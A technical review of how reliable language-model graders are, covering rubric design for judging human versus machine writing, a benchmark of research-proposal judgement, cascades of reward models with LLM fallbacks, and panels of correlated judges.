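The graders in both fiction studies date from 2024 and 2025. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning Autoresearch* that newer graders also disagree with expert writing. They removed the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion from computer science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write the missing section at about the original length. The same two models then compared the new sections with the originals, and a win counted only if the verdict was the same whichever section came first.

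The graders preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The researchers' test set had only 52 sections, so these percentages match 33 and 44 sections and have margins of error of 10 to 13 points. Using a rubric made the results worse. When GPT-5.6 designed the instructions for writing a rubric for each section, the model's version scored higher every time.

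Part of the problem was that the rubrics listed the claims, methods and results a section should convey, so a section earned more points the more of the paper it covered. The models summarized the whole paper in each section, while the human authors had left out details that belonged elsewhere.

Li and colleagues corrected this by rewriting the instructions for producing rubrics, without retraining the grader. Each rubric has four to six criteria. The grader gives each criterion a score s from 0 to 10, and software combines the scores using weights w that add up to 1:

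score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) × length factor

The length factor is 1 for texts close to the original length and falls to zero for those much shorter or longer. After each round, another model, Kimi K2.6, received the average scores of the human and model sections and the grader's reasons for its verdicts on each training example. It then revised the instructions to widen the gap in favour of the human sections. The researchers used 32 sections from eight papers to develop the instructions and tested them on 20 sections from five other papers.

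On the held-out papers, the human sections initially averaged 3.4 and the model's 7.6. The final averages were 5.0 and 2.7, so most of the reversal came from lower scores for the model's writing. The revised instructions give the most weight to whether a section sticks to its purpose. One minor detail from elsewhere in the paper caps the score for that criterion at 5 out of 10, and a list of results caps it at 2. The instructions also tell the grader not to penalise a section for omitting the paper's main methods or datasets where those belong in another section.

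The researchers repeated the process with continuations of novels by Nobel and Pulitzer winners and with sections of highly rated Wikipedia articles. The table shows the average human score minus the average model score when four graders used the revised rubrics. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote all the model texts.

| Grader | Paper sections | Novels | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | +1.65 | +4.52 | +2.64 |
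| Muse Spark 1.1 | +2.76 | +2.77 | +1.07 |
| Qwen3.8 | +1.95 | +2.22 | +1.10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.15 | −0.80 | −1.16 |

For paper sections, even the weakest grader, Qwen3.5-27B, favoured the human text once it had the right rubric. The graders had mainly lacked a convention about what belongs where. For novels and Wikipedia articles, Qwen3.5-27B still preferred the machine's text with the same rubrics that worked for stronger graders, so ability mattered as well. With the original rubrics, Muse Spark 1.1 had rated the prize-winning novelists almost the same as its own writing, with a gap of 0.16 points.

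This experiment assumes that the human originals are better. The revision process rewarded any criterion that separated human from machine text, even if it was unrelated to quality. Some of the resulting rules are debatable. For instance, the revised instructions discourage reporting exact results, which many good abstracts do. The human lead over GPT-5.6 did grow with the quality of the human paper, from 0.37 points for weak papers to 1.39 for strong ones, but Muse Spark 1.1 had rated the papers' quality, so this is not independent evidence.

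The researchers' own blind judgments support the rubrics indirectly. After training Qwen3.5-27B to score well on the rubrics, they preferred its paper sections to the untrained version's by 16 to 2, and its stories by 19 to 1. These tests compared the model with its untrained version, not with the original authors' writing. The original graders' preference for machine text may therefore be partly justified, or it may come from a general bias toward predictable text or the output of related models.

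### Research proposals

Judging a proposal is harder than judging a finished section, because the idea may fail for reasons nobody can see yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share AI safety researchers' preferences. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals answering 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their ratings in pairs and revised them.

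The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and rated them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference is the label, and one person supplied about 40% of the labels. To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with the ratings of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. These researchers agreed with the labels 77% of the time on the 85 pairs where they had a preference.

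The 19 models scored between 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 60% (Claude Fable 5); guessing would score 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest model and one of the smallest, scored 56%, while the much newer Claude Opus 5 scored 51%.

A score of 60% on 92 independent pairs would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The real margin is wider because the pairs draw on only 50 proposals, some of which appear ten times. If 19 graders had guessed independently on every pair, the best would have reached 60% about half the time, and their scores would have had a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The actual standard deviation is 5.1. The results are therefore compatible with no model having any skill at this task, and the ranking means little. Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62% when the prompt asked for its own judgement instead of a prediction of a particular researcher's rating.

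The strongest sign of skill is that Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and from 46% to 58% when it rated proposals one at a time. The nine models in the study released after Fable 5 did no better, scoring between 46% and 59%. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang reported in November 2026 that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. On 92 pairs, a score has to fall below about 40% to be clearly worse than guessing.

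The human figure is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The researchers used a fixed rule to decide which surplus pairs to drop, but when they simulated dropping pairs at random, the figure ranged from 70% to 82%. Without the four most frequent proposals, 52 pairs remain. On these, humans agreed with the labels about 70% of the time and Fable 5 scored 62%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

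Noisy labels lower the highest possible score but do not explain scores near 50%. As with the voters on MT-Bench, the agreement rate gives a rough ceiling. If all pairs are equally hard, a perfect grader would score about 87% here (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). On the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers agreed with the label, Fable 5 still scored only 64%.

Without the filters, the researchers' judgments would have been mostly noise. Before the discussions, they agreed on 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. In 17% of the disagreements they discussed, one of them had misread the proposal. More often they expected different experimental results (23%) or gave different weight to a project's importance, novelty and feasibility (21%), and more careful reading would not settle those disagreements.

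The raters' conventions explain part of the models' difficulty. When the prompt included the raters' written guidelines, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% and Opus 4.8's from 40% to 55%, though the other models gained less and a few scored lower. The guidelines said not to judge how well a proposal answered the research question, but the models often did so even with this instruction. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

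How the researchers chose the proposals may also put language models at a disadvantage as graders. Opus 4.6 wrote many more proposals than the study needed, and language models chose which to keep and which versions to polish. This probably removed the proposals that a language model could easily recognise as weak before the humans saw them. The remaining differences would be the hardest for such graders to detect, so the models might do better on an unselected set of ideas.

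A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More time might help with misreadings and unfamiliar prior work, but it would not reveal which projects succeed. *TastyBench*, an earlier test of research judgement, used an outcome as its label: how quickly a paper gathers citations. Models also predicted this badly, but its creators suspect that citation speed is a poor measure of a project's worth.

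## Combining a trained scorer with a zero-shot grader

In the test on English scripts, two reward models chose the preferred text far more often than almost all the zero-shot graders. Reasoning models did very well in JudgeBench's correctness tests, so using both kinds of scorer seems sensible. The usual design is a cascade. A trained scorer that needs little compute judges every item and passes those it scores with low confidence to a language model, the fallback, whose verdict replaces the trained scorer's.

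The argument that a cascade should be more accurate than either scorer alone has three premises:

1. The two scorers make errors on different items.
2. The trained scorer's confidence is low on the items it gets wrong.
3. The fallback is right on those items.

### What a cascade can gain

On the deferred items, the cascade gives the fallback's verdicts, so the two have the same accuracy there. They can differ only on the items the cascade keeps, and only where one scorer is right and the other wrong. This gives the identity that Rao and Callison-Burch use to analyse their cascades:

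gain over the fallback = (kept items only the trained scorer gets right − kept items only the fallback gets right) / all items

The same reasoning applied to the deferred items gives

gain over the trained scorer = (deferred items only the fallback gets right − deferred items only the trained scorer gets right) / all items

Take 1,000 items, with these invented counts:

| | Kept (700) | Deferred (300) |
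|---|---|---|
| Both right | 610 | 110 |
| Only the trained scorer right | 25 | 35 |
| Only the fallback right | 15 | 65 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 90 |

The trained scorer alone gets 780 items right and the fallback alone gets 800. The cascade gets 635 of the kept items and 175 of the deferred ones right, or 810 in all. It beats the fallback by 25 − 15 = 10 items, or one percentage point, and the trained scorer by 65 − 35 = 30 items, or three points. If the trained scorer costs 1% as much as the fallback, the cascade costs about 31% as much as the fallback alone.

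Suppose a better prompt lets the fallback correctly score 20 of the 90 deferred items that both scorers had wrong. The cascade rises to 830 correct items and the fallback alone rises to 820, so the cascade still leads by 10. A fallback that is right where the trained scorer is unsure makes the cascade better than the trained scorer, but this cannot make the cascade better than the fallback alone. The cascade can beat the fallback only if the trained scorer is confident and right on items that the fallback gets wrong.

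Correlated errors leave few items that only the trained scorer gets right. If the errors were independent, scorers of this accuracy would produce 156 such items (0.78 × 0.20 × 1,000). The example has 60, and the cascade keeps only 25 of them.

### Different strengths

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that trained scorers and LLM graders have different strengths. It compares its best reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, with an ensemble of all the language models used to label its data. The table shows accuracy on seven benchmarks.

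| Benchmark | What it tests | Reward model | LLM ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | chat, safety and reasoning | 97.8 | 93.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | choosing the best of several answers | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| PPE Preference | votes from Chatbot Arena | 79.8 | 75.7 |
| PPE Correctness | answers with a known solution | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| RMB | helpfulness and harmlessness | 89.3 | 82.6 |
| RM-Bench | small errors and misleading style | 96.0 | 89.0 |
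| JudgeBench | one right and one wrong answer | 83.4 | 87.8 |
| Average | | 88.6 | 86.0 |

The ensemble scores higher than the reward model on the two benchmarks built from answer keys and lower on those that depend more on people's preferences. RM-Bench is a partial exception, because it includes maths and code but the reward model still leads on it by seven points.

These averages don't show how often the ensemble and the reward model are wrong on the same item, but they set a minimum for how often the two differ. If the ensemble leads by 4.4 points on JudgeBench, it must be right and the reward model wrong on at least about 4% of the pairs. Using the ensemble for the two correctness benchmarks and the reward model for the other five would give an average of 89.5, about one point better than the reward model alone. Choosing between them item by item could gain more, if there were a way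 to predict which one is right.

The language models used as zero-shot graders also helped label the reward model's training data. Human annotators fully verified fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs. The language models labelled many of the others, with up to eight similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Some of the models' labelling errors have probably carried over into the reward model.

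The reward model's advantage on preferences may come from the human labels. Without examples or other human guidance, the language models matched the verified labels on 75% of objective pairs and only 63% of subjective ones. With human curation and retrieved examples, they matched 93% and 84%. In a smaller experiment, reward models trained without human guidance averaged about 74 after eight rounds of labelling, compared with 83 for the full method.

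The same pattern appears with newer graders. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared a weaker model from the Skywork series with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Skywork model scored 94.0% on RewardBench, slightly above GPT-6's 92.5%, but only 71.1% on JudgeBench, where GPT-6 scored 93.1%.

### Whether confidence finds the errors

Li and colleagues mainly studied Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe. They defined its confidence as the highest probability it gave to any answer. On 4,850 items from three benchmarks, Jev was right on 55.1% of the items where its confidence was below 0.6 and 97.8% of those where it was 1.

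A standard measure of this ability is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones. Jev scored 0.88 on RewardBench, 0.83 on HaluEval (judging whether evidence supports an answer), and 0.73 on JudgeBench. On rubric criteria with ordered levels, Rao and Callison-Burch found lower values, between 0.57 and 0.70 on six test sets and 0.49 on the learner essays, where a cascade would choose which items to defer almost at random.

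Confidence is also less reliable when a wrong answer looks good. On RM-Bench, 7.9% of Jev's verdicts with confidence of 0.9 or higher were wrong when the worse answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate.

Even well-calibrated confidence is of little use if the first scorer has no skill at the task. The survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a test of another decision model, CLM-v0.1-8B, by Nandakishore. The model's accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench was indistinguishable from guessing. If such a scorer were well calibrated, it would have low confidence on every item, and the cascade would send them all to the fallback.

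### Whether the fallback is right on the uncertain items

GPT-6 corrected many of the errors Jev made with low confidence. Jev was wrong on 96 items where its confidence was below 0.6, and GPT-6 was right on 63 of them. Over all items where Jev's confidence was below 0.9, GPT-6 scored 75.0% and Jev 67.7%. Above 0.9, they were nearly tied, with GPT-6 at 94.4% and Jev at 94.7%.

Jev and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332 items where Jev's confidence was 1. Keeping Jev's verdicts on these items saves the cost of calling GPT-6 without reducing accuracy, but it can hardly improve accuracy either.

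A stronger fallback doesn't always help, though. On 200 general responses that graders had to check for false statements without a reference text, Jev matched 53.5% of the human labels and GPT-5.4 matched 56.0%. Both were near chance, yet their average confidence was above 0.9, so a cascade would have kept most of Jev's bad verdicts and replaced the others with GPT-5.4 verdicts that were hardly better.

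### Sending unfamiliar pairs to a reasoning model

A trained scorer may be uncertain which of two answers is better because people disagree, and a stronger grader can't resolve that. It may also be uncertain because the pair is unlike anything in its training data, and then a model with broader knowledge could help. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) designed a cascade for this second kind of uncertainty in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*.

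The reward model takes both answers as input and estimates the difference in their rewards. This avoids a problem with reward models that score each answer separately. Two of those models can give very different scores but imply the same preferences, because only the differences between scores matter.

The model converts each pair of answers into a list of numbers, φ, and compares it with the pairs seen in training:

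u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ)

Here Σ is a matrix calculated from the training data and λ sets the scale. The term φᵀΣφ is small when the training data cover similar pairs well and larger when they don't. The model divides its estimated reward difference by u, so its preferences are weaker for pairs unlike the training data. If u exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that Xu and colleagues did not fine-tune for grading.

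They trained the reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,766 human preference pairs and tested the cascade on two benchmarks. For comparison, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

| RewardBench: pairs sent | By uncertainty | At random | RM-Bench: pairs sent | By uncertainty | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
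| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending random pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raises accuracy roughly in proportion to the number sent, as expected. Sending the uncertain pairs works better. On RewardBench, 42.5% of the calls produce 86% of the improvement that DeepSeek-R1 could provide, and on RM-Bench, 44.1% of the calls produce 69%.

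The cascade's overall accuracy does not exceed that of DeepSeek-R1 alone on either benchmark. The cascade is more accurate in a few categories, most clearly on RewardBench's chat pairs, where it reaches 98.3%, compared with 95.8% for the reward model and 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. The reward model must have correctly judged some chat pairs that DeepSeek-R1 would have got wrong.

Counting calls understates the extra time needed to select pairs by uncertainty, because DeepSeek-R1 spends longer on uncertain pairs. When DeepSeek-R1 judged 24.1% of the pairs in RewardBench, the test took 540 seconds with uncertain pairs and 361 seconds with random ones. Judging every pair with DeepSeek-R1 took 1,113 seconds. Selecting by uncertainty was still more accurate for the time spent, reaching 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while random selection took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

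### The effect on later training

Xu and colleagues also used the cascade to supply the reward for training a chatbot, again based on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of about 20,000 prompts, the chatbot wrote four answers. The training signal for each answer was its average estimated lead over the other three. When DeepSeek-R1 judged a pair, its verdict counted as a strong preference for one answer or as a tie.

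With the reward model alone, the trained chatbot won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, up from 24.5% before training. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 29.8%, while sending 17.5% at random raised it to 28.5%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another chat benchmark, the length-adjusted win rate was 25.4% with the reward model alone, 26.5% when uncertain pairs went to DeepSeek-R1, and 26.0% when random pairs did.

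These gains are small enough to be partly noise. Sending a random 6.4% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 lowered the Arena-Hard result by 1.6 points, to 26.5%, although replacing some of the reward model's verdicts with more accurate ones should not do harm. This unexplained drop is about as large as the best improvement. The comparison also does not include a chatbot trained entirely on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts, so it is unclear how much of the possible benefit the cascade captured.

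### Cascades on rubric scores

Rao and Callison-Burch used a harder test, comparing each cascade with the most accurate single scorer on the same data. They replayed recorded verdicts from nine test sets, with either Jev or Perplexity's Decider as the first model. The fallback was one of three low-cost models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The best single scorer could be one of these three or the decision model itself, including when it was asked the question in a different format.

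The confidence threshold was chosen in two ways. The "oracle" threshold is the one that works best on the test items, so it overstates the cascade's performance. The "cross-fitted" threshold was chosen on half of the data and tested on the other half.

Cascades with Jev first and a low-cost fallback beat the best single scorer by at most 2.7 points, even with oracle thresholds and the fallbacks reasoning at high effort. In the main experiment, the largest gain was 2.0 points with an oracle threshold and 1.5 with a cross-fitted one. On six of the nine test sets, the cross-fitted cascades did worse than the best single scorer, by 0.1 to 7.3 points.

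The largest gain in the main experiment came on HealthBench. The cascade kept 270 of Jev's 406 verdicts and sent the other 136 items to Gemini. Among the kept items, Jev was right and Gemini wrong on 18, while Gemini was right and Jev wrong on 10, so the gain over Gemini was 8/406, or 2.0 percentage points. A split of 18 to 10 could easily be due to chance.

A cascade can defer the right items to its fallback and still be less accurate than the fallback alone. At one threshold on HelpSteer2, the cascade deferred 51 items from Jev to Gemini. Gemini was right and Jev wrong on 16 of these, while the reverse was true of one. But on the 301 items the cascade kept, Gemini was right and Jev wrong on 32, while the reverse was true of 27. The cascade scored 52.8%, better than Jev's 48.6% but worse than Gemini's 54.3%.

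Cascades that run Jev first gain little because the LLM judges repeat almost all of Jev's most confident errors. Cascades that run the Decider first have a different limit, in that they gained at most 1.7 points over the best single scorer. On the learner essays, the best of them beat its fallback by 17.4 points, but only because the Decider was much more accurate than the fallback. The Decider alone did 3.7 points better than that cascade when asked for a score on an ordered scale.

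More expensive fallbacks from the same three companies didn't change the result much. On HelpSteer2, a cascade with Jev first and one of these fallbacks second scored 3.7 points higher than the best scorer in that experiment, but Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the cheaper models, would have beaten the cascade on its own. The largest gain over the best single scorer from either price range was 1.7 points.

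The savings are more substantial. Rao and Callison-Burch used half of the data to choose thresholds at which each cascade would match the best LLM judge's accuracy, then tested the cascades on the other half. With Jev first, the cascade cost less than half as much as that judge on seven of the nine test sets. On six of these, it cost 16% to 48% as much and was 0.2 to 1.8 points less accurate. When the LLM judges read each rubric as a whole instead of one criterion at a time, the savings exceeded half on only four test sets.

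These estimates assume that a deferred item costs as much as an average one. DeepSeek-R1 produces longer reasoning on uncertain pairs, so the real savings could be smaller.

### What the gain is measured against

The positive result of Xu and colleagues is consistent with the mostly negative one of Rao and Callison-Burch when the same comparisons are made for both. The table shows gains in percentage points, with oracle thresholds for the three rubric test sets.

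| Cascade | Items deferred | Over the first scorer | Over the fallback | Over the best single scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, RewardBench | 42.5% | +4.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Xu and colleagues, RM-Bench | 44.1% | +13.9 | −6.2 | −6.2 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, HealthBench | 33.5% | +4.2 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, RiceChem | 12.1% | +0.5 | +4.5 | −0.4 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, dialogue replies | 49.0% | +4.0 | +0.3 | −5.2 |

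All five cascades beat their first scorer, which is expected if the fallback is better on the uncertain items, but only one beats the best single scorer. Beating random routing is a weaker result, because it shows only that the uncertainty estimate carries some information about where the fallback helps.

On the dialogue replies, changing the format of Jev's question helped more than adding Gemini as a second scorer. The cascade, which combined Jev's choice among labelled options with Gemini's verdicts, reached 65.5%. Jev alone reached 70.7% when asked for a score on an ordered scale, at about 1/650 of Gemini's cost.

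The cascade from Jev to GPT-6 looks more successful. Li and colleagues fixed its threshold in advance and tested it on 1,610 new pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench. It sent 31% of the pairs to GPT-6, beat GPT-6 alone by 0.9 points (about 14 pairs), and cost 41% as much.

However, judging by accuracies on the two full benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about half a point higher than GPT-6 on this mix of pairs, which leaves the cascade a lead of roughly 0.4 points over Gemini. In a separate cost test, Gemini cost 41% as much as GPT-6. A user could therefore have gotten much of the cascade's benefit by switching from GPT-6 to Gemini. The cascade has a clearer advantage over Gemini on JudgeBench, where Gemini scored 87.4% and the cascade came within about a point of GPT-6's 93.1%.

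The savings shrink when the first scorer is weak. In a live test on 570 harder pairs, Jev trailed GPT-6 by 14 points. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and so saved only a quarter of the cost. Li and colleagues had set the thresholds cautiously, using 100 labelled pairs from each of the two sources. They estimate that with about 100 labels, picking the threshold that looks best carries a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy, compared with about 5% for their cautious rule.

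## Panels of several zero-shot graders

In a panel, unlike a cascade, several graders judge every item, and the result is their majority vote or average score. The other graders can outvote one grader's mistake only if they do not make the same mistake, so panels depend even more than cascades on graders making mistakes on different items.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for panels comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published a theorem about juries in 1785. Suppose each voter picks the right one of two options with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. Nine independent graders who are each right 68% of the time would be right about 87% of the time by majority. Voting lowers accuracy if each grader is right less than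 half the time. With nine independent graders who are each right 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 27% of the time.

Graders are independent if one grader's error on an item does not make the others more likely to err on it. Competent graders agree often even when they are independent. If all nine graders were wrong on exactly the same items, their majority would be right 68% of the time, the same as each grader alone.

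### Nine graders and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far language models fall short of independence when they grade the same items. The nine graders came from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli used 1,000 items each from MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, plus 1,000 pairs of AI answers from RewardBench. In MNLI and SNLI, the graders decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item in these three sets has labels from 100 people, and the most common label serves as the human label.

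To calculate the effective number of votes, record each verdict as 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. If the errors of k graders have the same variance σ² and an average correlation φ, then

variance of the average error = σ² · (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

For n independent graders the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On MNLI the average correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine graders provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes, compared with 1.96 from the first five. As the number of graders k grows, the number of effective votes n approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so adding graders with the same correlation would never bring the panel to three effective votes.

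| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single grader | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent graders | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel tied with its best member on MNLI and scored 2.5 to 6.5 points lower than it on the other three sets. The prediction for MNLI is higher than Condorcet's 87% mainly because independent wrong votes would split between two wrong options.

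On MNLI, all nine graders were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent and the average error rate were the same, all nine would be right on about 30 items and wrong on almost none. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one grader disagreed. Unanimity is therefore a useful signal, but its 9% error rate is far above the roughly 0.02% that Kohli calculates for independent graders.

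Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature barely affected the correlation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Using models from different companies did not help much either. The three most correlated pairs were all of this kind, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.603. This fits the findings of Elliot Kim and colleagues, who reported correlated errors among more than 350 models in 2025.

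### What the two votes leave out

Most of Kohli's items are ambiguous inference questions, not AI outputs. On MNLI, at least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. When annotators split almost evenly, a grader that picks the second most popular label counts as wrong, and several good graders may well pick that same label.

Contested items could account for about a fifth of the graders' correlation on MNLI and half of it on AlphaNLI, judging by Kohli's simulated human panels. Each panel consisted of ten labels drawn at random from the 100 for an item, so the votes were independent once the item was fixed. The panels still provided only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, because some items are more contested than others. By the formula above, that corresponds to correlations of 0.08 on MNLI and 0.16 on AlphaNLI. On the 179 clearer MNLI items, the model graders still provided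 only 2.67 effective votes.

RewardBench partly addresses the objection, since its items are AI answers with a definite label, and the correlation was highest there. Mistakes in the answer key may have inflated that correlation, because each one marks all the good graders wrong at once. Position bias may have inflated it too. All nine graders leaned towards answer A, and if they saw the answers in the same order, this bias would have caused shared errors that swapping the order could remove.

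The comparison with the best single grader has a different weakness, because users can't tell which grader is best without labels. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Someone who picked Claude for MNLI would have got 68.3% accuracy, 3.7 points below the panel. The panel beat eight of its nine members on MNLI and their average by 4.5 points, which is a fair reason for a user without labels to use a panel.

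Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the test on the three inference sets with 32 graders. The effective number of votes stayed between 1.97 and 2.23, as the formula's ceiling would suggest. They also calculated how many randomly chosen people would match the vote shares of all 100 annotators as closely as the panel's vote shares do. The result was 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. For a different panel of 32 graders, judging a separate set of online comments for toxicity, it was 1.5 people.

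The choice of members matters more than their number. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate graders and replaced at most two of them. The best replacements swapped strong graders that duplicated one another for graders ranked 15th or lower. This raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. But Li and colleagues chose and tested the new panels on the same items, so the small gains in accuracy may be due to chance. Membership can also change the results of an evaluation. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models and found that panel membership altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced by family.

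### The 2024 case for panels

Panels became popular through *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which seems to contradict Kohli's study. It compared GPT-4 with a panel of three small models from different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The graders checked whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. On Natural Questions, the panel agreed with human verdicts more than GPT-4 did, with a kappa of 0.763 against 0.627. Its ranking of chatbots was also closer to that of Chatbot Arena voters, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.778 against 0.667, and the panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4.

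GPT-4 was a weak baseline in the factual tests. Each of the three small models beat it on Natural Questions, where Haiku alone reached a kappa of 0.749. On HotpotQA, Haiku also beat the panel, 0.873 to 0.867. Much of GPT-4's deficit came from the prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. These prompts also contained worked examples, and without the examples GPT-4's kappa was only 0.518.

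The main finding of both studies is that a panel performs about as well as its best member. In 2024 that was good news, because the members were cheap and the usual alternative was an expensive model that did worse. The chatbot ranking is the better evidence for voting itself, because there the panel clearly outperformed its best member, GPT-3.5, which scored 0.730.

### Weighting the votes

A weighted vote could in theory recover some of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Kohli tried weighting each grader by its accuracy, which raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2% and left the other three results unchanged. Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method that estimates each rater's typical mistakes without labels, raised the result by 0.8 points on AlphaNLI and lowered it by 1.3 on MNLI. None of the stable methods closed more than 11% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent graders. Kohli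 concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation.

That conclusion is too strong. The graders' accuracies on MNLI range from 64% to 72%, so if votes are weighted by accuracy, the five weakest graders together outweigh the four strongest. Weights this similar can break ties but cannot overturn a majority. Giving all the weight to the best grader is also a form of weighting, and it would close 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Both methods need labels.

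CARE, a method by Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tries to remove shared errors without labels. It assumes that scores depend on the quality of the output and on confounders, meaning other features that sway many graders at once, such as length. The version for numerical scores starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows how two graders are related after accounting for all the others. CARE splits this matrix in two:

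inverse covariance = S − L

CARE separates direct links between particular graders from a few hidden factors that affect many graders. Most pairs of graders have no direct link. CARE assumes the strongest hidden factor is quality and weights the graders by how closely they follow it. A second version, for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences, uses three-way correlations between groups of graders.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small models on 12 datasets. It had the lowest average error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The largest reported reduction in error was 26.8%, compared with a majority vote on UltraFeedback. Compared with a plain average of the scores on that dataset, the reduction was 9%. The second version of CARE beat every rival method on five of the other six datasets. On one set of summaries, it scored 81.4%, against 71.8% for the best rival. The tables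 do not compare CARE with the best single grader, a test that Kohli's panels failed.

CARE depends on the assumption that the strongest shared factor is quality. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot confirm this. Write the score from grader j as true quality q plus an error eⱼ, and let h be any feature of the answer, such as its length:

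q + eⱼ = (q + h) + (eⱼ − h)

If every grader overrates a long answer of quality q by h, the scores are the same as if its quality were q + h and no grader overrated it. Distinguishing these cases requires information beyond the scores. Zhao and colleagues suggest collecting a small set of human ratings when the assumption is doubtful.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) estimates how sharply each grader's scores change with quality and gives more weight to graders whose scores change more. On three benchmarks, the resulting scores correlated better with human ratings than those of the other methods tested. But AGORA assumes that graders are independent once quality is fixed, so if they share a preference for long answers, it could treat length as quality and give the most weight to the graders with the strongest preference. *VoirDire* (2026) instead gets outside information by making controlled changes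 to the graded material and recording how the graders' scores shift together. It then reduces the influence of those shared shifts on later scores.

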